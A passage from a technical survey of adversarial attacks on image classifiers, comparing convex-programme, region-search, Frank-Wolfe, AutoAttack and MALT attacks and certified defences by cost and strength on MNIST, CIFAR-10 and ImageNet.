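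Zhang and colleagues' programme can exclude successful images that have a pattern other than the assumed one, and it can permit images for which the assumed pattern is wrong. They call it a convex relaxation, but a relaxation must permit every solution of the original problem.

The programme measures the distance from the clean image in every iteration, whereas DeepFool minimises each step separately. With λ = 0, the programme therefore avoids the wasted first step in the earlier example, where DeepFool ended at (−1, −1) although (0, −1) was enough.

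### Why an unchanged pattern is enough

Suppose the attacker solves the programme with pattern a and gets the image x, and the real network also has pattern a at x. Then x fools the real network, up to a possible tie between the target and another class. The proof goes through the layers in order:

1. The real pattern of the first layer is a₁, so a₁ has a 1 exactly where W₁x + b₁ is zero or positive. Multiplying by a₁ therefore gives the same result as applying the ReLU, and the programme's y₁ is the real output of the first layer.
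2. The second layer of the real network receives this same y₁, and its real pattern is a₂. By the same argument, the programme's y₂ is the real output of the second layer.
3. Repeating this for every layer shows that the programme's logits are the real logits. The programme requires the target's logit to be the largest, so it is the largest in the real network too.

If λ is zero, the solution also gives the smallest successful perturbation among images with pattern a, because every successful image with that pattern satisfies the programme's constraints. A successful image with another pattern may be closer to x₀.

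### When the pattern does not settle

In the running example, the margin is L = 1 with gradient (2, −1, 2). The third hidden unit has weights (3, 1, −2) and is off, with an input of −0.4. The minimum-norm solutions under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ leave this unit off, so the real margin is exactly zero and the attack stops after one programme.

Under ℓ1 with λ = 0, lowering coordinate 1 or coordinate 3 by 0.5 is equally good for the programme. If the solver picks coordinate 3, the input of the third unit rises to 0.6 and the unit switches on. For this new pattern the affine margin is

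−1 + (17, 4, −8)·η,

which is already negative at η = 0. The second programme therefore returns the clean image, where the unit is off, and the attack alternates between the two images for ever.

A small positive λ prevents this, because the ℓ2 penalty makes the best solution divide the change equally between coordinates 1 and 3, lowering each by 0.25. The third unit's input falls to −0.65, the pattern stays the same, and the attack succeeds.

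A larger λ generally keeps successive images closer together, which helps the pattern settle but can make the perturbation larger. Zhang and colleagues start with a small λ and raise it until the pattern settles. They then restart from the resulting image and try smaller values again, which usually produces a smaller perturbation.

They always found a λ that worked in their experiments, but such a λ does not always exist. For example, with the one-coordinate margin from earlier, 1 − max(0, η − 1) − max(0, −η − 2), both units are off at the clean input, so the affine margin is 1 everywhere and the first programme has no solution for any λ.

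### Results on a small network

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 ReLU units. They attacked the first 500 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine incorrect labels for every image, and compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's and with an iterative fast gradient attack. All three succeeded in all 4,500 attempts on each dataset, so they are compared by the size of their perturbations. For each image, the columns for the easiest target use only the incorrect label that needs the smallest perturbation, and those for the hardest target use only the one that needs the largest.

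| Attack | MNIST, ℓ∞, average | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, easiest target | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, average | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, hardest target | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient | 0.134 | 0.0046 | 0.0198 | 0.0379 | 0.740 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.117 | 0.0051 | 0.0181 | 0.0299 | 0.648 |
| Convex programmes | 0.114 | 0.0035 | 0.0149 | 0.0256 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the convex programmes reduced the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbations by 18% compared with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the average ℓ2 size by only 0.5%. A likely reason is that a convex solver handles both norms directly, while their attack minimises the ℓ2 norm directly but has to approach the ℓ∞ norm through a penalty with a falling threshold.

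Zhang and colleagues report that they matched the size of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 in a third of the runtime. With equal runtime, their perturbations were 13% smaller on average. The full 18% reduction took twice the runtime, mostly to adjust λ.

The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. This is unsurprising, since the programme uses logits and so avoids the saturated softmax that defeats FGSM. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from the iterative fast gradient attack. Their attack's average ℓ∞ perturbation against the retrained network was 0.0262, compared with 0.0295 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

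Zhang and colleagues made a small change to the programme to produce adversarial examples that also work on other networks. They required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least a chosen gap. On MNIST, with a gap of 40, over 90% of the ℓ2 examples also fooled a second network trained with defensive distillation, a higher share than with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The network limits what these results show. LeNet-300-100 classifies about 98% of MNIST images correctly but only about 57% of CIFAR-10 images, far below a good convolutional network. The paper does not mention excluding images that the network already misclassifies. For such an image, the network already predicts one of the nine "incorrect" targets, so the smallest perturbation is zero. Including these images would lower the average perturbation sizes, especially for the easiest target. This would probably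 not change which attack ranks first, but it would make the absolute sizes hard to interpret.

### Staying inside a linear region

The pattern check is necessary because the programme lets the solution leave the set of images with the assumed pattern. An attacker can prevent this by adding a constraint for every hidden unit that keeps its input at or above zero if the unit is on, and at or below zero if it is off. The images that satisfy all these constraints form a polytope, called a linear region, on which the network is affine. Every solution is therefore valid for the real network, without any iteration.

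Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, solve this programme in the clean image's own region, with the runner-up class as the target. They call it a convex restriction, the opposite of a relaxation, because it removes permitted images instead of adding them. The distance it finds is therefore never below the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the running example, the sign constraint for the third unit is 3η₁ + η₂ − 2η₃ ≤ 0.4. This rules out lowering coordinate 3 by 0.5 and leaves the correct choice, coordinate 1. (The printed constraints accidentally swap the outputs of units that are on and off.)

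Under ℓ∞, the restricted problem is a linear programme with at least one inequality per hidden unit. Most of these inequalities have no effect on the solution, so Bastani and colleagues first solve the programme without them. They then add the ones that the solution violates and solve again, repeating until the solution violates none. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this cut the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

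Bastani and colleagues estimated how often an adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ distance of 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. On the MNIST network, the linear programme found one for 7.15% of test images, compared with 1.32% for L-BFGS. FGSM with ε = 20 found one for only 1 in 10,000 images. Part of the gap between the linear programme and L-BFGS may come from the norm. Bastani and colleagues describe the L-BFGS attack as penalising the ℓ∞ size, but Szegedy and colleagues' original penalises the ℓ2 size, which would put it at a disadvantage when distance is measured in ℓ∞.

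Bastani and colleagues then trained the network further on adversarial examples. Two rounds with L-BFGS examples lowered the share of vulnerable images from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear programme, so the network had mostly learned to resist the L-BFGS attack. Training on examples from the linear programme lowered the share measured with the linear programme to 5.03%.

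### Searching region by region

The nearest adversarial example may lie outside the clean image's region. In the one-coordinate example, that region runs from −2 to 1 and contains no successful perturbation. The programmes for the regions on either side return −3 and 2, and keeping the smaller perturbation gives the exact solution, η = 2. For an untargeted attack with several rival classes, the attacker solves one programme for each combination of region and rival class. The number of regions is finite but grows exponentially with the size of the network, so checking them all is impractical for large networks.

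Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, check a random selection of regions. They start from DeepFool's solution and use a binary search to move it back to the decision boundary. They then pick random points near the best perturbed images found so far and solve the ℓ2 programme in each point's region. They sample regions instead of moving to a neighbouring one because the solution usually lies where many sign constraints meet, and far too many regions border that point to check them all. With their settings, the attack examines at most 1,531 regions per image.

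Croce and Hein could compare their attack with the true optimum on two MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. They computed the optimum by mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's state by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Their attack found the optimal perturbation for all 50 test images, in about 2 seconds or less per image, whereas mixed-integer programming took more than 1,000 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average 3% and 7% larger than the optimum for the two networks, and DeepFool's were 12% and 14% larger.

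Larger networks have too many regions for such reliable results. In 16 of 18 experiments, on networks with up to 10,240 hidden units, the region search found smaller perturbations on average than Carlini and Wagner's attack, by 1.3% to 9.0%. On individual images it could do much worse, and one perturbation was almost four times as large as theirs. Croce and Hein took 79 images on which their perturbation was at least about 5% larger than Carlini and Wagner's and repeated the search six times from its own best result. It then found a smaller perturbation than Carlini and Wagner's on 24, so some of the failures came from stopping too early.

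*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the attack to convolutional and residual networks, the largest with over 2.8 million neurons. Storing the sign constraints for such a network would take too much memory, so the solver works on the dual of the quadratic programme. It needs only products of the constraint matrix with vectors, which the network's own layers can compute. The attack checks 400 or 500 regions and records activation patterns to avoid solving the same region twice. It was usually at least as strong as the best of PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its advantage was largest for ℓ2 attacks on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, where the other attacks sometimes made the network look much more robust than it was.

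### Attacks and certificates

An attack that finds a successful perturbation of size 0.3 proves that the smallest one has size at most 0.3, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, for example by proving that no perturbation below 0.1 changes the label.

Convex programmes can provide certificates if they permit too much instead of too little. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, first bound the input s of every ReLU unit over the whole norm budget. If s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, they replace the unit's exact output by any number v with

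v ≥ 0, v ≥ s and v ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. If the unit cannot switch within the budget, the conditions give its exact output. Minimising the gap between the correct class and a target, which is the attacker's goal, then becomes a linear programme. If the minimum is positive for every target, no perturbation within the budget can change the label, because the programme includes every output the real network can produce.

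Solving such a programme for every image and target would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, a maximisation problem in which every feasible point gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They compute one such point with a single backward pass through a modified network, where a unit that might switch has slope u/(u − l) instead of 0 or 1. The bound subtracts ε times a dual norm, as in the earlier infeasibility proof. If no unit can switch within the budget, the bound equals the gap on the clean image minus ε times the dual norm of the gap's gradient, which is exactly the value the closed-form attack reaches.

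In the one-coordinate example, the linear programme certifies every budget below 2, and the region search finds a successful perturbation at 2, so the bounds are equal there too. In general they differ, because the relaxation does not capture how units depend on each other. Suppose two units both receive η, and the margin is 1 + 2·max(0, η) − 2·max(0, η). The margin is always 1, so no perturbation succeeds. In the relaxation, however, the two units can have different outputs for the same η. At η = 0 the first can output 0 and the second ε/2, which lowers the relaxed margin to 1 − ε, so the programme certifies only budgets below 1.

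Wong and Kolter also trained networks to make their bound as good as possible. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 0.05 for a dataset of human activity measurements. The true worst-case error lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Training | Error under PGD | Certified upper bound on the error |
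|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | For the certificate | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | For the certificate | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | Ordinary | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity | For the certificate | 21.52% | 21.90% |

For the ordinary image networks, the certificate proves nothing at these budgets. Training networks for the certificate makes the bounds tight but raises the error on clean Fashion-MNIST images from 9.36% to 21.73%. This training also takes a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

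### Polynomial threshold classifiers

For some simpler classifiers, a single convex programme can either find an attack or certify robustness, with a proven limit on the gap between the two. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies polynomial threshold classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of a polynomial in the input. Given an ℓ∞ budget ε, its algorithms either find an adversarial perturbation of size at most γε, where the approximation factor γ measures the gap, or certify that none of size ε or less exists.

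A polynomial of degree 1 is a linear classifier, for which the sign step is optimal, so γ = 1. For degree 2, the attacker has to maximise a function of the form

g(η) = ηᵀAη + b·η + c,

where a positive value means that the label changes. The quadratic term makes this as hard as the regression attack under ℓ∞. The remedy there was to accept a slightly lower value within the budget. That may be useless here, because if c is very negative, even 94% of the largest possible increase may leave g below zero. Awasthi and colleagues instead insist on reaching the full maximum and let the perturbation exceed the budget.

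They use the same kind of semidefinite relaxation as for regression, but the vector uᵢ for each coordinate may have any length up to ε, and an extra unit vector u₀ stands for the constant 1. If the relaxed maximum is negative, so is the true one, and this certifies the input. If it is positive, the attacker turns the vectors back into numbers:

1. Set ηᵢ to uᵢ·u₀ plus a random normal number, with the random numbers correlated so that the average of ηᵢηⱼ equals uᵢ·uⱼ. The average of g then equals the relaxed maximum, which is at least the true maximum.
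2. Repeat the draw several times and keep the best result. Each draw has at least a fixed positive probability of reaching the average.

Each random number has a standard deviation of at most ε, and the largest of n such numbers is typically of order ε√(log n). The factor γ is therefore a constant times √(log n), which is about 2.6 for a 784-pixel image and only 3.5 for a colour image with 150,528 coordinates. A factor of smaller order seems unlikely, because it would improve on the best known algorithm for maximising a quadratic function over choices of signs, a much-studied problem.

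Awasthi and colleagues extended the relaxation to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but without a comparable guarantee. They tested the attack on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to resist PGD at ε = 0.3. It succeeded on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded and on 244 of 800 where PGD had failed. Each semidefinite programme took about 200 seconds to solve. To keep the rounded perturbations within 0.3, they had to solve the relaxation for a budget of 0.021. The attack in this experiment therefore operates at about 14 times the budget that the same programme could certify.

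## Cost and strength compared

The attacks described so far range from a single sign step to semidefinite programmes that take minutes to solve. To compare them, we need a common unit of computation and a measure of strength that works for both the norm-constrained and minimum-norm programmes.

### Counting gradients

An attack's running time also depends on the hardware and the code. For example, Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked logistic regression on MNIST with FGSM and with one step of the Frank-Wolfe method. Each attack needs one gradient, but FGSM took 228 times as long, so most of the difference must come from the implementation.

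The gradient evaluation is a steadier unit of cost. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The table gives the cost per input for a classifier with K classes and an attack with T steps.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per input | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one-step margin attack | 1 | Negligible |
| Basic iterative method, PGD, Algorithm 1-T, Frank-Wolfe | T | Small under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
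| PGD with R random starts | R × T | Small under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
| DeepFool | K − 1 per iteration | Negligible |
| Carlini-Wagner | T for each value of c | Negligible |
| Convex programme with a fixed activation pattern | K − 1 per programme | Solver time |
| Quadratic attack on a regression model | One per output | Singular vectors or a choice of signs |

With ten classes, three iterations of DeepFool take as much computation as 27 steps of PGD. With a thousand classes, one iteration requires 999 gradients unless the attacker considers only some of the rival classes. Computing the full Jacobian of an autoencoder takes 784 backward passes for an MNIST image and 979,200 for a colour image of 680 × 480 pixels.

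The count for DeepFool assumes that the attacker backpropagates the difference between two scores, which takes one backward pass. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the two gradients separately, so they need twice as many passes.

Gradient counts leave out solver time, which can make up most of the running time of attacks like Zhang and colleagues' convex programmes. They also don't show which gradients can be computed in parallel. A GPU can compute DeepFool's gradients for different classes at the same time, whereas each step of PGD needs the result of the one before.

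### Fooling ratio and distortion

An attack with a fixed budget either changes the label or fails, so researchers judge it by its fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified, or by the accuracy that remains. For a network with a test error of 13.8%, a fooling ratio of 99% leaves an accuracy of 0.9%. A minimum-norm attack is meant to change every label, so researchers usually measure its distortion, the mean or median size of its perturbations.

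These measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A needs perturbations of size 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 on three images, and attack B needs 0.03 on each. A has the lower median and B the lower mean. With a budget of 0.02, A succeeds on two images and B on none. With a budget of 0.05, A still succeeds on two, but B succeeds on all three.

Plotting the fooling ratio against ε avoids having to choose a single number. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, because the fooling ratio at ε is the share of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run, so the attacker has to repeat it at other budgets or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. This search takes little compute for FGSM, because the gradient at the clean input is the same for every ε and each new budget needs only a forward pass to check the label.

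### The margin attack on four undefended networks

Balda and colleagues compared their attacks with FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and random noise under ℓ∞ budgets. On MNIST they attacked a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they attacked two larger convolutional networks, Network in Network (NIN) and a 40-layer DenseNet.

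The one-step margin attack, Algorithm 1, had a higher fooling ratio than FGSM. Its iterative version, Algorithm 1-T, outperformed DeepFool and PGD. The iterative attacks generally did better than the one-step attacks, but on one network for each dataset the gap was not always significant. These results appear only as curves, without numerical values for the differences.

Under ℓ∞, the attack differs from FGSM only in its objective, so the objective must explain why it beats FGSM. The objective may also explain why it beats PGD. If Balda and colleagues ran PGD as they describe it, PGD had no real random start, so the result is weak evidence about how the attack compares with PGD using several restarts. In their first paper, they also included PGD among the attacks but claimed to beat only DeepFool.

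With ten classes, each DeepFool iteration computes nine gradients and each step of Algorithm 1-T computes one, so Algorithm 1-T probably did not beat DeepFool by using more gradients. However, measuring the fooling ratio at a fixed budget favors Algorithm 1-T, because it uses the budget to push the margin as low as it can, while DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes.

### What the robustness table implies about linearisation

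Balda and colleagues also compared the robustness of the four networks by the average relative size of DeepFool's perturbations, by their own one-step ratio L/‖∇L‖₁, and by the smallest ε at which DeepFool's fooling ratio exceeds 99%.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool's relative size | One-step ratio | ε for over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
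| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order, so the one-step ratio was enough to predict the ranking without running an attack. It predicted the distances better for some networks than for others. DeepFool's figure is 6% above the ratio for the fully connected network and 26% above it for LeNet-5, but about three times the ratio for both CIFAR-10 networks.

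The two columns use slightly different units, because DeepFool's measure divides each perturbation by the ℓ∞ norm of the image and the one-step ratio does not. For pixels between 0 and 1, this norm is the value of the brightest pixel. It is implausible that the division produces a threefold gap, because the brightest pixel in a typical photograph would then need a value of about a third.

Two other differences between the measures should make the one-step ratio larger. It is computed using only the class with the second-highest score, and it uses probabilities, which exaggerated the distance in the earlier two-class example.

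The gap therefore suggests that the margin on the CIFAR-10 networks starts out steep and then flattens. For example, a margin of e^(−η) − 0.06 has a one-step ratio of 0.94 but reaches zero only at η = 2.81, three times as far. Some of the gap may also arise because DeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation. In either case, a single linearisation at the clean image estimated the distance fairly well on MNIST but greatly underestimated it on CIFAR-10.

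### Frank-Wolfe attacks under ℓ∞

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and on 250 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. They tuned each attack's settings by grid search. In the table, MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, and distortion is the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST iterations | MNIST distortion | ImageNet success | ImageNet iterations | ImageNet distortion |
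|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

FGSM reached the target class on only three of the 250 ImageNet images, while computing a few more gradients was enough to succeed on all of them. A targeted attack with a thousand classes is a hard test for a method that linearises only once.

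The Frank-Wolfe attack also uses momentum, which seems to account for most of its speed. On ImageNet, MI-FGSM needed 3.7 fewer iterations than PGD, and Frank-Wolfe saved only another 0.2 iterations. Its advantage in distortion is clearer. Its distortion was 61% lower than the other iterative attacks' on ImageNet, though only about 8% lower on MNIST.

That comparison favours Frank-Wolfe, because PGD and MI-FGSM are not designed to produce perturbations smaller than the budget. It would be fairer to compare the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds. The success rates cannot rank the three iterative attacks either, since all reached 100%. The ImageNet budget of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, more than three times the 4/255 used in later tests of robust ImageNet models.

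Chen and colleagues also tested a black-box version, which estimates gradients from the network's scores on pairs of slightly shifted images. It succeeded on 98.4% of ImageNet images with about 15,100 queries per image, compared with 88.0% and 26,300 queries for a PGD-based attack. The white-box version, which has access to the network's weights, needed only about five gradients.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks under ℓ1

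Under ℓ1, projection takes more computation, so Frank-Wolfe methods should have a larger advantage. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested this in December 2025, but only with very small budgets. The largest on CIFAR-10 was 64/255, which is enough to change one colour value by about a quarter of its range.

With this budget, ten steps of the plain Frank-Wolfe method lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-56 network from 94.37% to 92.08%. Accuracy fell to 92.13% with momentum and 92.10% with away steps. These results differ by at most five images in 10,000, so neither variant visibly improved the attack here.

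PGD lowered the accuracy only to 94.19%, but this reflects its step rule more than its use of projection. Its perturbations changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 colour values by less than 0.0001 on average, whereas the best ℓ1 step changes only one value. Projecting a sign step onto the ℓ1 ball would explain the dense result, because all entries of the step have the same size and the projection shrinks them equally. An ℓ1 attack such as Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD would have been a stronger baseline.

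The 20.9% accuracy listed for FGSM in the same table is not comparable with the other results, because FGSM ran under an ℓ∞ budget. At 64/255, it can change each of the 3,072 values by about 0.25, which gives an ℓ1 size of up to 771.

The results for a vision transformer appear to contain a copying error. The row for ten Frank-Wolfe steps repeats the four accuracies and the average number of changed values from the ResNet-56 table, and only the running time differs. Korotkova and Katrutsa base their claim about the strength of the ten-step attack on this row, which leaves the claim unsupported. With five steps, Frank-Wolfe lowered the transformer's accuracy from 97.28% to 97.21% at the largest budget, a difference of seven images in 10,000.

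### How one-step attacks mislead

A network can resist FGSM without being robust. Suppose the budget is 1 and the margin depends on one coordinate:

L(x + η) = 1 − 0.1η − 3·max(0, −η − 0.2).

The margin's slope at the clean input is −0.1, so a one-step attack moves right to η = 1, where the margin is still 0.9 and the attack fails. But the margin is negative for every η below about −0.55 and falls to −1.3 at η = −1. Taking more steps from the clean input does not help, because they also follow the slope to the right.

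A random start does help, because PGD succeeds if it starts below −0.2, which happens with probability 0.4 for a uniform start.

This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the clean input no longer leads to the perturbations that fool the network. Defences can cause it by saturating the softmax, as defensive distillation does, or by adding random or non-differentiable operations. Balda and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who in 2018 broke seven of nine uncertified defences presented at one conference as white-box secure.

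Training on FGSM examples can unintentionally produce the same effect. For each image, it penalises the loss only at the corner of the budget to which the gradient points. The network can reduce this penalty by becoming robust throughout the budget or by bending its loss so that the gradient points to a harmless corner. The margin above would fully satisfy the FGSM training objective. Madry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples could resist FGSM and still fail against PGD.

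Two simple checks can expose a misleading attack. A larger budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a network's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing perturbations that would succeed. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the whole image, so every attack should succeed. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, FGSM still failed on 2.4% of images under ℓ∞ with no limit on ε, and an implementation of DeepFool failed on 1.7%.

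### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail when the gradient is misleading, so a reliable evaluation needs several different attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four that need no tuning. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, July 2024) described it as the state of the art and the leading attack on RobustBench, the standard benchmark for robust classifiers. The paper also gives the number of passes AutoAttack makes for an image on which all four attacks fail.

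| Part of AutoAttack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted | 100 | 100 |
| APGD on a logit loss, nine targets | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square, untargeted | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its logit loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides a gap between two logits by the spread among the highest ones. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone does not weaken the gradient. Square changes random patches of the image and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

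The targeted parts try only the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits, because trying every class would take too long. On ImageNet this leaves out 990 classes, and one of them may be the easiest to reach.

### Choosing targets with MALT

Melamed and colleagues address this weakness with a targeting rule called MALT. It takes the 100 rival classes with the highest logits and computes the ratio cₗ/‖vₗ‖ for each, where cₗ is the logit gap and vₗ its gradient at the clean image. It then runs APGD against the nine classes with the smallest ratios. DeepFool uses the same selection rule, but MALT applies it only once, at the start.

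The rule is exact for a linear classifier under ℓ2. (The signs in the printed lemma are reversed, so applying it as written would mean picking the most distant class and stepping away from it.) Under an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant norm of vₗ is ℓ1, so ranking classes with the ℓ2 norm can give a different order if some gradients are much more concentrated than others.

MALT uses 1,000 backward and 900 forward passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total of 9,727, but it reduces backward passes by less than half. Most of the total reduction comes from leaving out Square and FAB, which together account for 7,727 passes.

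Melamed and colleagues tested nine robust networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. MALT was 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 to 5.2 times as fast on ImageNet. The speedup was smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's early attacks succeeded on more images, leaving fewer for its slow ones.

MALT was only slightly stronger than AutoAttack, lowering accuracy under attack by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. For Swin-L, a vision transformer, accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images in 5,000. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT also fooled the network on every image where AutoAttack succeeded. In two of their examples, the classes that MALT reached ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never targeted them.

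Ranking all the classes instead of 100 candidate classes did not change the accuracy of Swin-L, so computing the extra gradients had no benefit. Replacing APGD with FAB gave an accuracy of 60.64%, higher than with the usual version of MALT or with AutoAttack.

MALT does not include Square, so it has no part that works when gradients are uninformative. All nine networks tested came from a benchmark of robust models, and the results do not show that MALT could replace AutoAttack on a defence that masks its gradients.

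### How nearly linear the networks are

MALT relies on the ranking of the targets staying much the same between the clean image and the edge of the budget. To test this, Melamed and colleagues moved from each clean image x towards the edge of the budget in 100 equal parts and measured

‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + η)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network's output. The ratio is zero for a linear function. They found it very small along random directions and larger along the gradient, where small changes accumulated.

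Its average along the gradient was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign of near-linearity at the distance of typical adversarial examples. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they compare only one network per dataset, and the two networks also differ in architecture and budget.

They also prove a result for two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. If the attacker moves the input perpendicular to this subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes little compared with its own length. This is because gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random initial values. A wide layer of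 random units behaves almost linearly over moderate distances.

The theorem covers single-output networks that are much simpler than those in the experiments. However, MALT can work under weaker conditions because the linear approximation only has to rank the targets roughly.

### AttackBench and equal query limits

Papers that introduce a new attack often give it more passes through the network than its rivals, or use different networks. Cinà and colleagues tried to remove these differences in AttackBench. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget that succeeded, to allow comparison with minimum-norm attacks.

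Their score, optimality, uses the curve of accuracy against ε. For each image they take the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found, and these perturbations give the curve of an ideal combined attack. If a network has clean accuracy ρ and the ideal attack brings it to zero at ε₀, an attack with area A under its curve has optimality

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where A* is the area under the ideal curve and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.045 and A* = 0.03, the optimality is 0.045/0.06 = 75%. The final score averages this value over the networks.

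The table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The first two rows use the best implementation of each attack, and the remaining rows use the worst.

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

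A version of APGD that tries several target classes scored highest, at 97.6%. On ImageNet it reached 99.2%, and the basic iterative method reached 98%. The iterative attacks derived from FGSM were therefore close to the best known results, while FGSM itself was among the worst attacks under ℓ∞.

DeepFool scored even lower than FGSM, although it used more than six times as many backward passes. This does not contradict Balda and colleagues, because they tested only undefended networks and four of the five CIFAR-10 networks here had defences. But it makes wasted steps a more plausible explanation for part of the threefold gap in their robustness table.

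The limit on passes caps each attack's computation, but some attacks use much less than others. DeepFool stops once the label changes and leaves most of its allowed passes unused. By default, most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps per run and repeat the run for several values of c. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it drastically, so its score measures its performance under a tight limit, not what it can achieve with more time.

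Under ℓ2, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) was the best attack on both datasets, though it tied with APGD on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%. DDN follows the normalised gradient, shrinking its budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure. It thus approaches the minimum-norm problem through a series of norm-constrained steps.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, as the closed-form solutions of the norm-constrained programme do. No first-place attack used a fixed step size, which suggests that large early steps followed by smaller ones work better than the equal steps of Algorithm 1-T.

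The implementation could matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD reached 97% optimality in one library but only 39.1% in its original code. The original code used cross-entropy, while the library used DLR, a margin-based loss. This fits Balda and colleagues' finding that a margin can be a better objective, but the library can also adjust the budget for each image, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

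Another library ran APGD from five random starts by default instead of one. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, its version reached an optimality of about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search could reach smaller budgets.
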